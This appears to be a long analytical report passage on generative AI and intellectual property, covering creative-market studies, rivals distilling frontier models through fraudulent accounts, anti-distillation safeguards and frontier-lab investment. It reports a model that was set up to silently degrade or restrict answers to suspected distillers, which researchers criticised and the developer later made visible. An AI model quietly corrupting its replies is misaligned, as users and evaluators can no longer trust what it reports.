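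Goold (2024), in *Generative AI and creativity*, compared visual art copyright registrations in the United States and Canada. The American office registers only human-made work, while Canada's had accepted some entirely AI-generated works and a picture that listed an AI painting app as co-author. Three major image generators became public between April and August 2022. Goold expected Canadian registrations to rise after that and American registrations to fall, as some artists switched to tools whose output they could not register there.

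American registrations averaged about 766 fewer a month after August 2022 than they had from January 2017 until then (p = 0.001). Canadian registrations rose by 6 a month, which could easily be chance (p = 0.715).

The American result looks much weaker when the cut-off is moved. Goold repeated the calculation with a cut-off of August 2019, three years before the image generators, and still found a drop of 576 registrations a month. American registrations were falling over the whole period, and if they fall by the same number every month, a simple before-and-after comparison shows the same drop wherever the cut-off is placed. About three-quarters of the measured drop can therefore be explained without AI.

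The pandemic and late reporting could account for the rest. The American register listed 1,648 visual works for January 2024, 221 for February and 8 for March. Goold suspected a delay in reporting. If so, the figures for late 2023 may also have been too low.

Even a real drop would be hard to interpret. An artist who switched to Midjourney and made twice as many pictures would stop appearing in new American registrations, because the new pictures would not qualify. Registrations can therefore fall because people make less art or because they make more of it with AI. Most artists never register their work anyway. Goold seems right to conclude that the exercise reveals "not very much" about creativity.

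### How much people make

People arguing about AI and creative work often confuse quantity, quality and originality. Quantity is the number of works people make, quality is how much buyers value them, and originality is how much they differ from existing works. A thousand competent pictures of a sunset would increase quantity a lot but add very little originality.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) provides the best evidence on quantity. It studies one of the largest stock image platforms, where businesses, bloggers and journalists pay a monthly subscription to use a set number of pictures. In December 2022 the platform began to accept AI images if sellers labeled them, but it did not allow AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam compared searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with searches such as "Starbucks",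 where they were mostly absent. The data covered 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million images.

Allowing AI images raised the number of artists active each month by 88% and the number of new images by 78%, or about 4,900 a month. Sales rose by 39%. Because the number of images grew faster than sales, the average image became roughly a fifth less likely to sell. Growth was faster in percentage terms in small, specialized subjects, and in some of these almost all new images came to be made with AI.

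Some artists sell in both kinds of market, so the arrival of AI may also have affected the comparison group. For example, an artist who stopped photographing tennis balls might have taken more pictures of coffee shops, which would make AI's effect on the number of images look smaller than it was.

Book releases have seen a similar increase. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel showing that the number of new releases almost tripled after 2022. The paper's own study covers 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector and matched the results to daily sales on Amazon. The table shows sales and revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after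 release.

| Share of text detected as AI | Books | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of all sales in the sample by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission.

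Of 824 authors who released a book with more than 25% AI text, 311 published more per month afterwards. The increase came mostly from the 385 who released more such books, 287 of whom raised their output. One author reportedly published more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a single year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per book.

### Why thin protection did not stop them

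Neither study compares a market where AI outputs had copyright with one where they did not, so neither can show how many more works people would have made with stronger protection. But both show that people will produce AI works in very large numbers without a secure legal right to stop copying.

Sellers in both markets also had some practical protection. The image platform set the same prices for AI and human images and paid all artists 33% of the net price, so Yang and Zhang's φ was close to 1 there, regardless of copyright law. Buyers were paying for a large searchable collection and some assurance about where the pictures came from. Stock image customers also get only a license, so they never expected to own the picture, as a client who commissions a logo does.

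Secrecy protected the novelists. None of them disclosed any use of AI, so a rival who wanted to reprint one of their books could not tell which passages were free to copy and which a human had written. The books may therefore have been fairly well protected in practice, despite having little legal protection. The market could look quite different if everyone knew which books were free to copy and cheap reprints appeared the next day.

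### Whether the works are any good

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a program on sales from before the platform accepted AI images, then using it to predict how likely each new image was to sell. New images scored about 2% higher once AI was allowed. Part of the gain came from artists who stayed on the platform but did not use AI, which suggests that the weaker artists among those not using AI had left.

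The program measures quality only roughly. Given one picture that sold and one that did not, it would pick the one that sold about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Its scores also reflect buyers' tastes before AI images arrived, so they don't show whether buyers later got tired of a style. A 2% gain in these scores is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, but not that it improved much.

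Books with AI text do worse on average. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel found that books flagged as AI from a 1,000-word preview got lower ratings and sold less than other books. The sales figures in the table fit this finding, and books with more than 25% AI text made up only 10% of the top 5% of the market.

The average matters less to readers than it may seem, because they do not have to buy the failures. By 2026, 31% of the books that newly entered the top 25 in each sampled genre had more than 25% AI text. Waldfogel found the same mix of failures and surprise hits in digital music. Readers still have to find the good books, however, and authors' failure to disclose AI use makes this harder.

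### Whether the works are new

On the image platform, variety rose by 28% to 35%, depending on the measure. Goldberg and Lam described each picture's content with 1,046 numbers and calculated how far new pictures were from the average picture in the same market before AI. This shows that the new images differed from what was already on sale. It is weaker evidence that they differed from each other, because a thousand images with the same unusual lighting would all be far from the old average.

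Chakrabarty and colleagues used a stricter test of originality. They measured how much of each novel consisted of phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the internet. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". A high score means that a book shares a lot of distinctive wording with a few earlier books, but it does not prove that anyone copied a particular one.

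Among the 200 highest-earning books in each group, these phrases covered 41.6% of the books with more than 25% AI text and 37.2% of the books with none. The figure was 19.1% for books that won or were nominated for major literary prizes. AI books that earned more also tended to share more of this wording. There was no such link for books without AI text, but the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

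The best-selling AI novels were somewhat less original in their wording than human bestsellers, but the difference between human bestsellers and literary novels was about four times as large. Readers of genre fiction return for familiar kinds of story, and self-published authors were reusing familiar language without help from AI. The measure covers only wording, so a novel with a new plot but ordinary sentences would score badly.

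The results for images and books don't really contradict each other. An image can be unlike the typical stock photograph and still draw heavily on the work of a particular artist in the system's training data. It would count as new under Goldberg and Lam's measure, but might not under a test like the one for books.

### Sellers who work without AI

About 23% fewer artists who worked without AI were active on the image platform each month. They produced about 800 fewer images, and their sales fell substantially. Waikar (2025) summarized the study for Stanford's business school in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. The title is a little too simple, because the newcomers who sold AI images were artists too, and Goldberg and Lam did not calculate the overall gain or loss.

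Human artists fared better in markets for pictures of people. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, which may be harder to get for a generated face. This legal requirement is unrelated to copyright in AI outputs, but it may have kept part of the market open to photographers.

The most striking figures for books are also the least reliable. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. But the sample started almost empty because it includes only books released since January 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalog would have grown 13-fold by early 2026. By the later quarters, many of the books were also past their peak sales, which would lower average revenue per book with or without AI.

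Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem. Between 2023 and 2025, early revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres for books with no AI text. These figures exclude AI books, so weak sales of AI books cannot explain the fall. In the eighth genre, which covers fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text had spread latest and least there, which fits the view that competition from AI caused the fall elsewhere. But a single exception is weak evidence, and readers may simply have wanted more fantasy. The researchers describe the link as observational.

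These losses came from competition, and copyright in AI outputs would not have prevented them, because it would stop people from copying an AI romance but not from generating another one. Such copyright might even increase the competition by making AI more attractive to authors. The finding matters more for lawsuits over training data. In the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that a flood of competing works could defeat a fair use defense, but he found no adequate evidence of such a flood. The study of novels begins to supply that evidence.

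Goldberg and Lam also warn that if human artists keep leaving, future AI models may have less original work to train on. Yang and Zhang's model predicts the same result when AI outputs pay well and the company gets human work for free.

### Projects that cost a lot

A stock image or a self-published romance costs little to make, especially with AI. F in the break-even condition is so small that a few sales cover it, and a seller can afford a hundred failures. A film or a drug candidate needs many people to commit money long before there is anything to sell. The growth in pictures and novels provides very little evidence about whether people would fund films or drug candidates without protection.

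AI does not always remove the expensive part of a project. A freelancer in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* described clients who use AI to get 60% to 70% of the way through a program and then cannot finish it. Whoever pays for the rest has the most to lose if a rival can copy the finished program.

Counting new works also hides the loss of expensive ones. If weak protection led to 5,000 more pictures a month and one fewer cancer drug a year, the total number of new works would rise by nearly 60,000 a year. The missing drug would not appear in the figures, because a project that never starts leaves no product to count.

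Few expensive projects yet provide evidence about weak protection, because films with some AI effects keep their copyright and companies can still patent a compound found with AI if a person conceived it. So a boom in AI-designed drugs would not show that companies will pay for clinical trials without exclusive rights, because most would probably expect a patent.

Patent counts would not settle the question, for much the same reason that Goold's registrations did not. If an inventor relied so heavily on AI that nobody qualified for a patent, the invention would be missing from the count even if it reached the market. Patents could also rise because companies got better at documenting their employees' contributions. It would be more useful to follow promising compounds from discovery, including those with no eligible human inventor, and record which ones companies took into clinical trials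 and which they dropped.

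## Copying between AI developers: training on a rival's outputs

Training a frontier model costs far more than making a stock image or a romance novel, and rivals already use distillation to copy part of the result. Distillation itself is legal, and frontier developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

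### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. A developer first sends the teacher many requests, such as for a proof, a working program or a plan for a long task. The developer then filters the answers. It can run each program to see whether it works, check calculations against known results, and have another model score the other answers. Finally, it trains the student on the requests and the remaining answers.

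The student is usually a model that can already write fluently. In training, it predicts the teacher's answer one short piece of text at a time, and software adjusts its weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. The adjustments aim to reduce

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first piece of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A piece to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that chance to 90%, the same piece adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions more like the teacher too.

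A company that distills its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to text it did not choose, which contain more information than the answer alone. A rival usually sees only the answer, but it can also have the teacher grade other answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well.

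The last step is to test the student on questions it has not seen. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a good result on one test can mislead, because the student may have lost abilities the test does not cover. For example, a student could match its teacher's score in school mathematics and still be much worse at noticing that a question makes no sense.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

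Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). Chinese companies had developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material.

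In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying for o1 again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this reuse is what attracts developers who are short of computing power.

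Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from the same Shanghai university and the food delivery company Meituan described using an OpenAI model to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such teams.

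People published these papers under their own names, so they evidently saw little to hide. But a paper about one training set is weak evidence of how much a company's main product depends on distillation. In the documents that Reuters read, the Chinese government encouraged distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but did not tell companies to distill American models.

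### The scale that laboratories report

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said they had concentrated on coding, multi-step tasks and the use of software tools. OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

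Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside fraud and cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's new figures, which are all minimums. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to rough daily averages.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
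|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These counts depend on Anthropic's judgment about who was behind each account. The company had earlier told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. If both figures are right and complete, Alibaba made more than 120 million exchanges in July alone. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in its February report from technical data and, in some cases, from what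 other companies had seen, but outsiders can't check this.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a rival gained. The Shanghai project used only about 5,000 answers, and a single exchange can be one line or a whole program. Judging by the counts, though, the answers seem cheap compared with the model. At a hypothetical average price of five cents each, 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.6 million. That excludes what the rival would have to pay for its own base model, chips and engineers.

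### What the law leaves to the developer

Copyright in outputs gives the developer almost no protection, so the developer has to rely on contracts, trade secrets, limits on access and appeals to the government.

AI developers most commonly use contracts to try to stop rivals from training on their outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley, surveys similar terms from other companies. Microsoft barred customers from using its outputs to improve any other AI service. Meta included such a term even for Llama 2, an open-weight model, but dropped it for Llama 3.1 and required most models built on Llama to carry the Llama name.

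Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these terms. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or a court order to stop. One obstacle is preemption, under which federal copyright law overrides state law that does the same job. Contracts fall under state law, so if Congress has left a text free to copy, a contract term that forbids copying it looks like a private copyright. Courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce such terms, while courts elsewhere are more willing.

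Another obstacle is that a rival who finds a model's answers on a public website never agreed to the developer's terms. Antitrust law and similar doctrines may also make a term unenforceable if its purpose is to prevent competition. Henderson and Lemley expect federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give developers little help.

This analysis seems strongest for an ordinary customer that trains a model on answers it paid for. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false names would be in a weaker position, because deception is a separate complaint from copying. Even then, a developer that won in an American court might find it hard to collect money from a company in China.

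Terms that two businesses negotiate are probably more useful than terms that millions of people accept with a click, because each business knows who the other is and has a relationship to lose. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how companies use contracts to decide who benefits from what an AI system learns, since that learning often matters more in the long run than any single output.

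Trade secret law is more useful for protecting a model's weights than for protecting answers the developer sells to the public. American trade secret law allows a buyer to study a product and work out how it was made, but not to get a secret by lying. A developer might therefore have a better claim if a rival used deception to obtain something ordinary customers never see. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer.

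### Limiting access, and what it costs

Because the law offers little protection, Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely more on technical measures. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it has built systems that look for patterns typical of distillation. In October 2026 it reported early results showing that its safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much data rivals collected, which may not reflect how good the rivals' next models are.

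Safeguards against copying also affect other customers. According to EconoTimes, some developers had to change how their software connects to Claude, and the safeguards could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests could wrongly refuse up to a million of them.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it altered the model's responses to suspected distillers without telling them. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected because this could distort evaluations. Someone measuring how well the model reasons might unknowingly test a weakened version. Anthropic also silently limited some answers to questions about AI development, a restriction it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *10th June 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" (Willison,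 2026).

Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible. Suspected distillers now get answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and are told so. *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the apology, in which the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said invisible ones had let it release the model sooner and affect fewer innocent users. For researchers, though, a few mistaken refusals are probably less harmful than wrong answers they can't detect.

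### How much ability carries over

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues, found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and impressed human raters, but closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training data did not cover. Those models were weak by current standards, and developers now train on detailed reasoning as well as finished answers, so newer experiments are a better guide to what copying can achieve now.

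*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested one method of distillation on student models of four sizes. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on a test of hard mathematics and a test of programming.

| Student's size, in parameters | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 billion | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 8 billion | −1.0 | +0.6 |

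The larger student models had plenty of room to improve. The one with 4 billion parameters solved only 48% of the mathematics problems before distillation, and it solved no more afterwards. A more capable model may already have most of the abilities this method can transfer.

*Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of systems that recommend items to users, found that distillation improved students of every size but transferred less when the teacher was much larger than the student. A small student can gain more points than a larger one and still finish further behind the teacher. If the teacher scores 80, for example, distillation might lift a small student from 20 to 30, leaving it 50 points behind, and a larger one from 70 to 75, leaving it 5 behind. A developer that wants to come close to a frontier model therefore seems to need a large model of its own to start from.

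A stronger teacher model doesn't always train a better student. *DOPD* (2026) reviews evidence that a limited student can have difficulty learning from a very powerful teacher's answers. Teachers also pass on different skills. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), three teachers each trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student to summarize and classify articles. A reasoning model's student wrote better summaries than a much larger model's student, scoring 75.1 against 71.0. The larger model's student was better at classification, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two.

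Students also inherit their teachers' errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examined 30 teacher-student pairs of models that classify sprays of particles from physics experiments. Distillation brought every student's predictions closer to its teacher's, by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added, but the mistakes it added were ones the teacher also made. When a student did better than its teacher without help, distillation made it worse.

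A developer that trains on a rival's outputs might also obtain training data the rival paid for. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that models can recite parts of their training data. If the rival spent millions of dollars on expert-written examples, its model's answers may include some of that material. How much gets copied this way is still uncertain.

None of these experiments reproduces the case that worries American developers, in which a large laboratory trains a very big model on millions of a rival's best answers. The student language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the Alibaba model in the Shanghai project had 72 billion. The experiments support the view that distillation transfers particular skills, often cheaply, but they provide little evidence that a rival can copy a whole frontier model this way.

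### Whether distillation closed the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

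Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some Americans who want to punish the companies agree. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that distillation helped Chinese laboratories get their models to reason. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a new approach to reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot independently developed its method for running many agents at once. He expects that ending the copying would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

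The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. Only the companies accused of distillation could do this, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own account, since American developers want government protection and Chinese developers want credit for their work. The public evidence shows that distillation was common and probably useful, but not that it was the main cause.

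When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting on anything that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Also in July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called the technique neutral and accused the United States of a double standard, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

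Fedasiuk agrees that American laboratories distill Chinese open-weight models. But the comparison is weak, because anyone can download and run those models, while Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories broke its rules even to get access to Claude.

The charge of a double standard is stronger when it concerns training data. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in developers who call it fair use to train on the public's data but try to stop others from training on their models' outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that critics made a similar point after Anthropic's February announcement, because the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. A distiller may have accepted terms that forbid distillation, though, and most authors never had the chance to impose such terms. On the other hand, the authors' books were protected by copyright, and the outputs of AI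 models mostly aren't.

### Proposals to stop it

The US government first offered cooperation, with the White House saying in April 2026 that it would share intelligence with American companies and help them develop best practices, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that any of this would worry Chinese laboratories.

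Stronger proposals followed. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports a bill in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hansen also wants the government to put the laboratories on its Entity List, which would require American companies to get a license to export to them, and argues that this would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a model trained on another model's outputs is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

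*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reasons that a laboratory needs advanced chips to use what it extracts, so fewer chips would mean less distillation. The former Alibaba engineer's account suggests an opposite effect, because a shortage of chips makes rivals' outputs more attractive. Tighter controls could reduce Chinese laboratories' capacity to distill while increasing their incentive to do it.

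Fedasiuk opposes a ban on distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce one, because any customer who receives answers can turn them into training data, and that a ban that worked would protect two or three frontier laboratories while hurting every other developer. He wants the government to use existing laws to punish large-scale fraud instead. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, goes further. Asked about the Chinese campaigns, he said "I would do nothing" and suggested that there could be an American distillation regime, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

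The concern about smaller companies is reasonable. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* trained two of its students on only 401 articles, which almost any company could afford to do. A ban on distilling closed models would not have affected that project, because all three of its teachers were open-weight models. But under such a ban, a small company that needs the abilities of the best closed models would have to get permission from a possible competitor.

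Henderson and Lemley warn that terms against using a model's outputs to build competing models discourage honest research, because a university group that trains a student model on those outputs in order to study it may technically break them. They would let courts refuse to enforce such terms and leave it to legislatures to ban harmful uses. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that fill their contracts with unenforceable ones. Both proposals would weaken the contracts that developers rely on to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

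A rule against fraud seems better than a rule against distillation, because it would cover the conduct Anthropic describes without restricting a start-up or a university that uses its own name. It would not help a developer whose paying customers openly train on its answers. It might also provoke retaliation, since China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies on these grounds.

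### Dependence on the leader

The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by whoever had the most advanced models. Anthropic's account of MiniMax fits this concern. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

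Bessent drew a stronger conclusion, that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That may be true of a company that does nothing else, which would also have no other way to improve its model if the leader cut off access. The physics experiment shows how imitation can hold back a student that would have done better alone. But a developer can use distillation to give its model a good start, then improve it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers it can check, where the teacher's ability does not set a limit. A company that invests in such research may eventually overtake its teacher.

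## Investment and concentration among frontier AI developers

A company that wants to overtake the developer whose outputs it trains on needs chips, researchers and investors willing to pay for both. Arrow's account predicts that investors will hold back if rivals can copy the result. Teece's predicts that profit will go to whoever owns what a copier also needs, such as data centers and customers, which would favor a few large firms. Boldrin and Levine's model suggests that copying will spread good AI models to many sellers and push prices down. Events in 2026 provide a rough test of each prediction.

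### Capital for frontier developers

In November 2026 Anthropic raised more money in a share offering than any company had before. The offering was for 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81 billion in total (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares and existing holders sold the rest, so the company received roughly $79 billion before fees. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March (Your AI Reference, 2026).

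The developers' spending plans are even larger. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other contracts for computing power and infrastructure that will cost it $900 billion over several years, with $70 billion due within a year. The share offering therefore covers just over a year of these payments.

Revenue has also grown very quickly. Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. Operating profit is normally calculated after subtracting research costs, but adjusted figures exclude some costs, often including staff pay in shares.

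Ortutay describes Anthropic as unprofitable under standard accounting rules. But Mowshowitz explains that a loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes after Anthropic's shares had risen, and that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. OpenAI's position in 2025 was weaker. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes reported accounts that show OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

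Free copying has not cut these companies off from capital. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the same months that Alibaba, by Anthropic's count, collected 151 million exchanges with Claude.

Investors became more nervous that autumn. On 5 November an index of American chip makers fell by as much as 11.2% during the day, and Nvidia fell 9%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had lost at least half of their value in a month. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. They also worried about higher interest rates and whether the spending on AI would pay off.

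Reuters does not mention copying among these worries. Doubts about returns could include a fear that cheap rivals will force prices down, but the election result and the cost of borrowing explain the timing better. Anthropic went ahead with its offering two weeks later, at a price above the range it first announced.

### The investment nobody observes

High investment doesn't show that copying is harmless, because investment might have been higher without it. Suppose investors put $100 billion into frontier models one year, and the next year would put in $300 billion if nobody could copy the models but only $200 billion if anyone could. With copying, investment would double but still be $100 billion lower than without it, and no company's accounts would show the difference.

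Copying could also raise total spending. If rivals catch up within months, a developer may have to pay for its next model sooner, much as a clothing firm has to replace a copied design. Some of the extra money might go into a race that benefits customers very little.

Investors who bought shares in November may also have expected weak protection to be temporary. Anthropic has reported large cuts in the amount of data distillers can collect, and a bill against distillation is before Congress.

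The totals also don't show what the money buys. Much of the computing power that Anthropic has ordered will be used to answer customers' requests rather than train new models, so not all of the $900 billion counts toward F, the fixed cost that copying makes hard to recover. Distillation also can't copy a data center, so if copying pushed developers to spend more on data centers and less on research that others could imitate, total investment might not change.

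Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can better test how much copying costs developers. They could compare the shares' price movements with those of other technology shares in the hours after unexpected news about copying, such as a court decision on whether a developer can forbid customers to train rival models. A sharp relative rise after a ruling in developers' favor would suggest that investors think copying costs developers a lot. This test would measure the expected effect on profit rather than investment, because a developer could earn more from its existing models without investing more in new ones.

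### Computing power and customers

Frontier models are expensive to train and fairly cheap to run, which favors developers with many customers. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $100 a year per customer to run. In the first year, a developer with ten million customers spends $200 per customer, while one with a million customers spends $1,100. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that such economies of scale push the industry strongly toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several.

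Copying weakens this advantage. If the smaller developer can reproduce most of the model for $50 million, its cost falls to $150 per customer, less than the leader's. It can then undercut the leader if it has enough computing power to serve its customers and some way to reach them. Whoever controls the computing power and access to customers determines how much of this cost advantage the smaller developer can keep.

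Some leading developers rent computing power from companies that compete with them or own part of them. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. Google, which sells its own frontier models, supplies chips to Anthropic and owned about 14% of it before the share offering, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry.

Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs until May 2029. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Three months of these payments equal about 22% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX has its own AI business, so it can do well whether Anthropic's models or its own succeed.

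Microsoft and SpaceX do not keep all of these payments as profit, because they have to buy chips and electricity. Stock market values suggest that investors expect the developers to keep a good share of the profit. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion on the day its shares began trading, almost half as much as Microsoft or Nvidia. If all the profit were going to the owners of chips and data centers, Anthropic should be worth much less, because it rents both.

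Countries also differ in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite pictures to study Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The researchers counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks.

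Horinger's estimated computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

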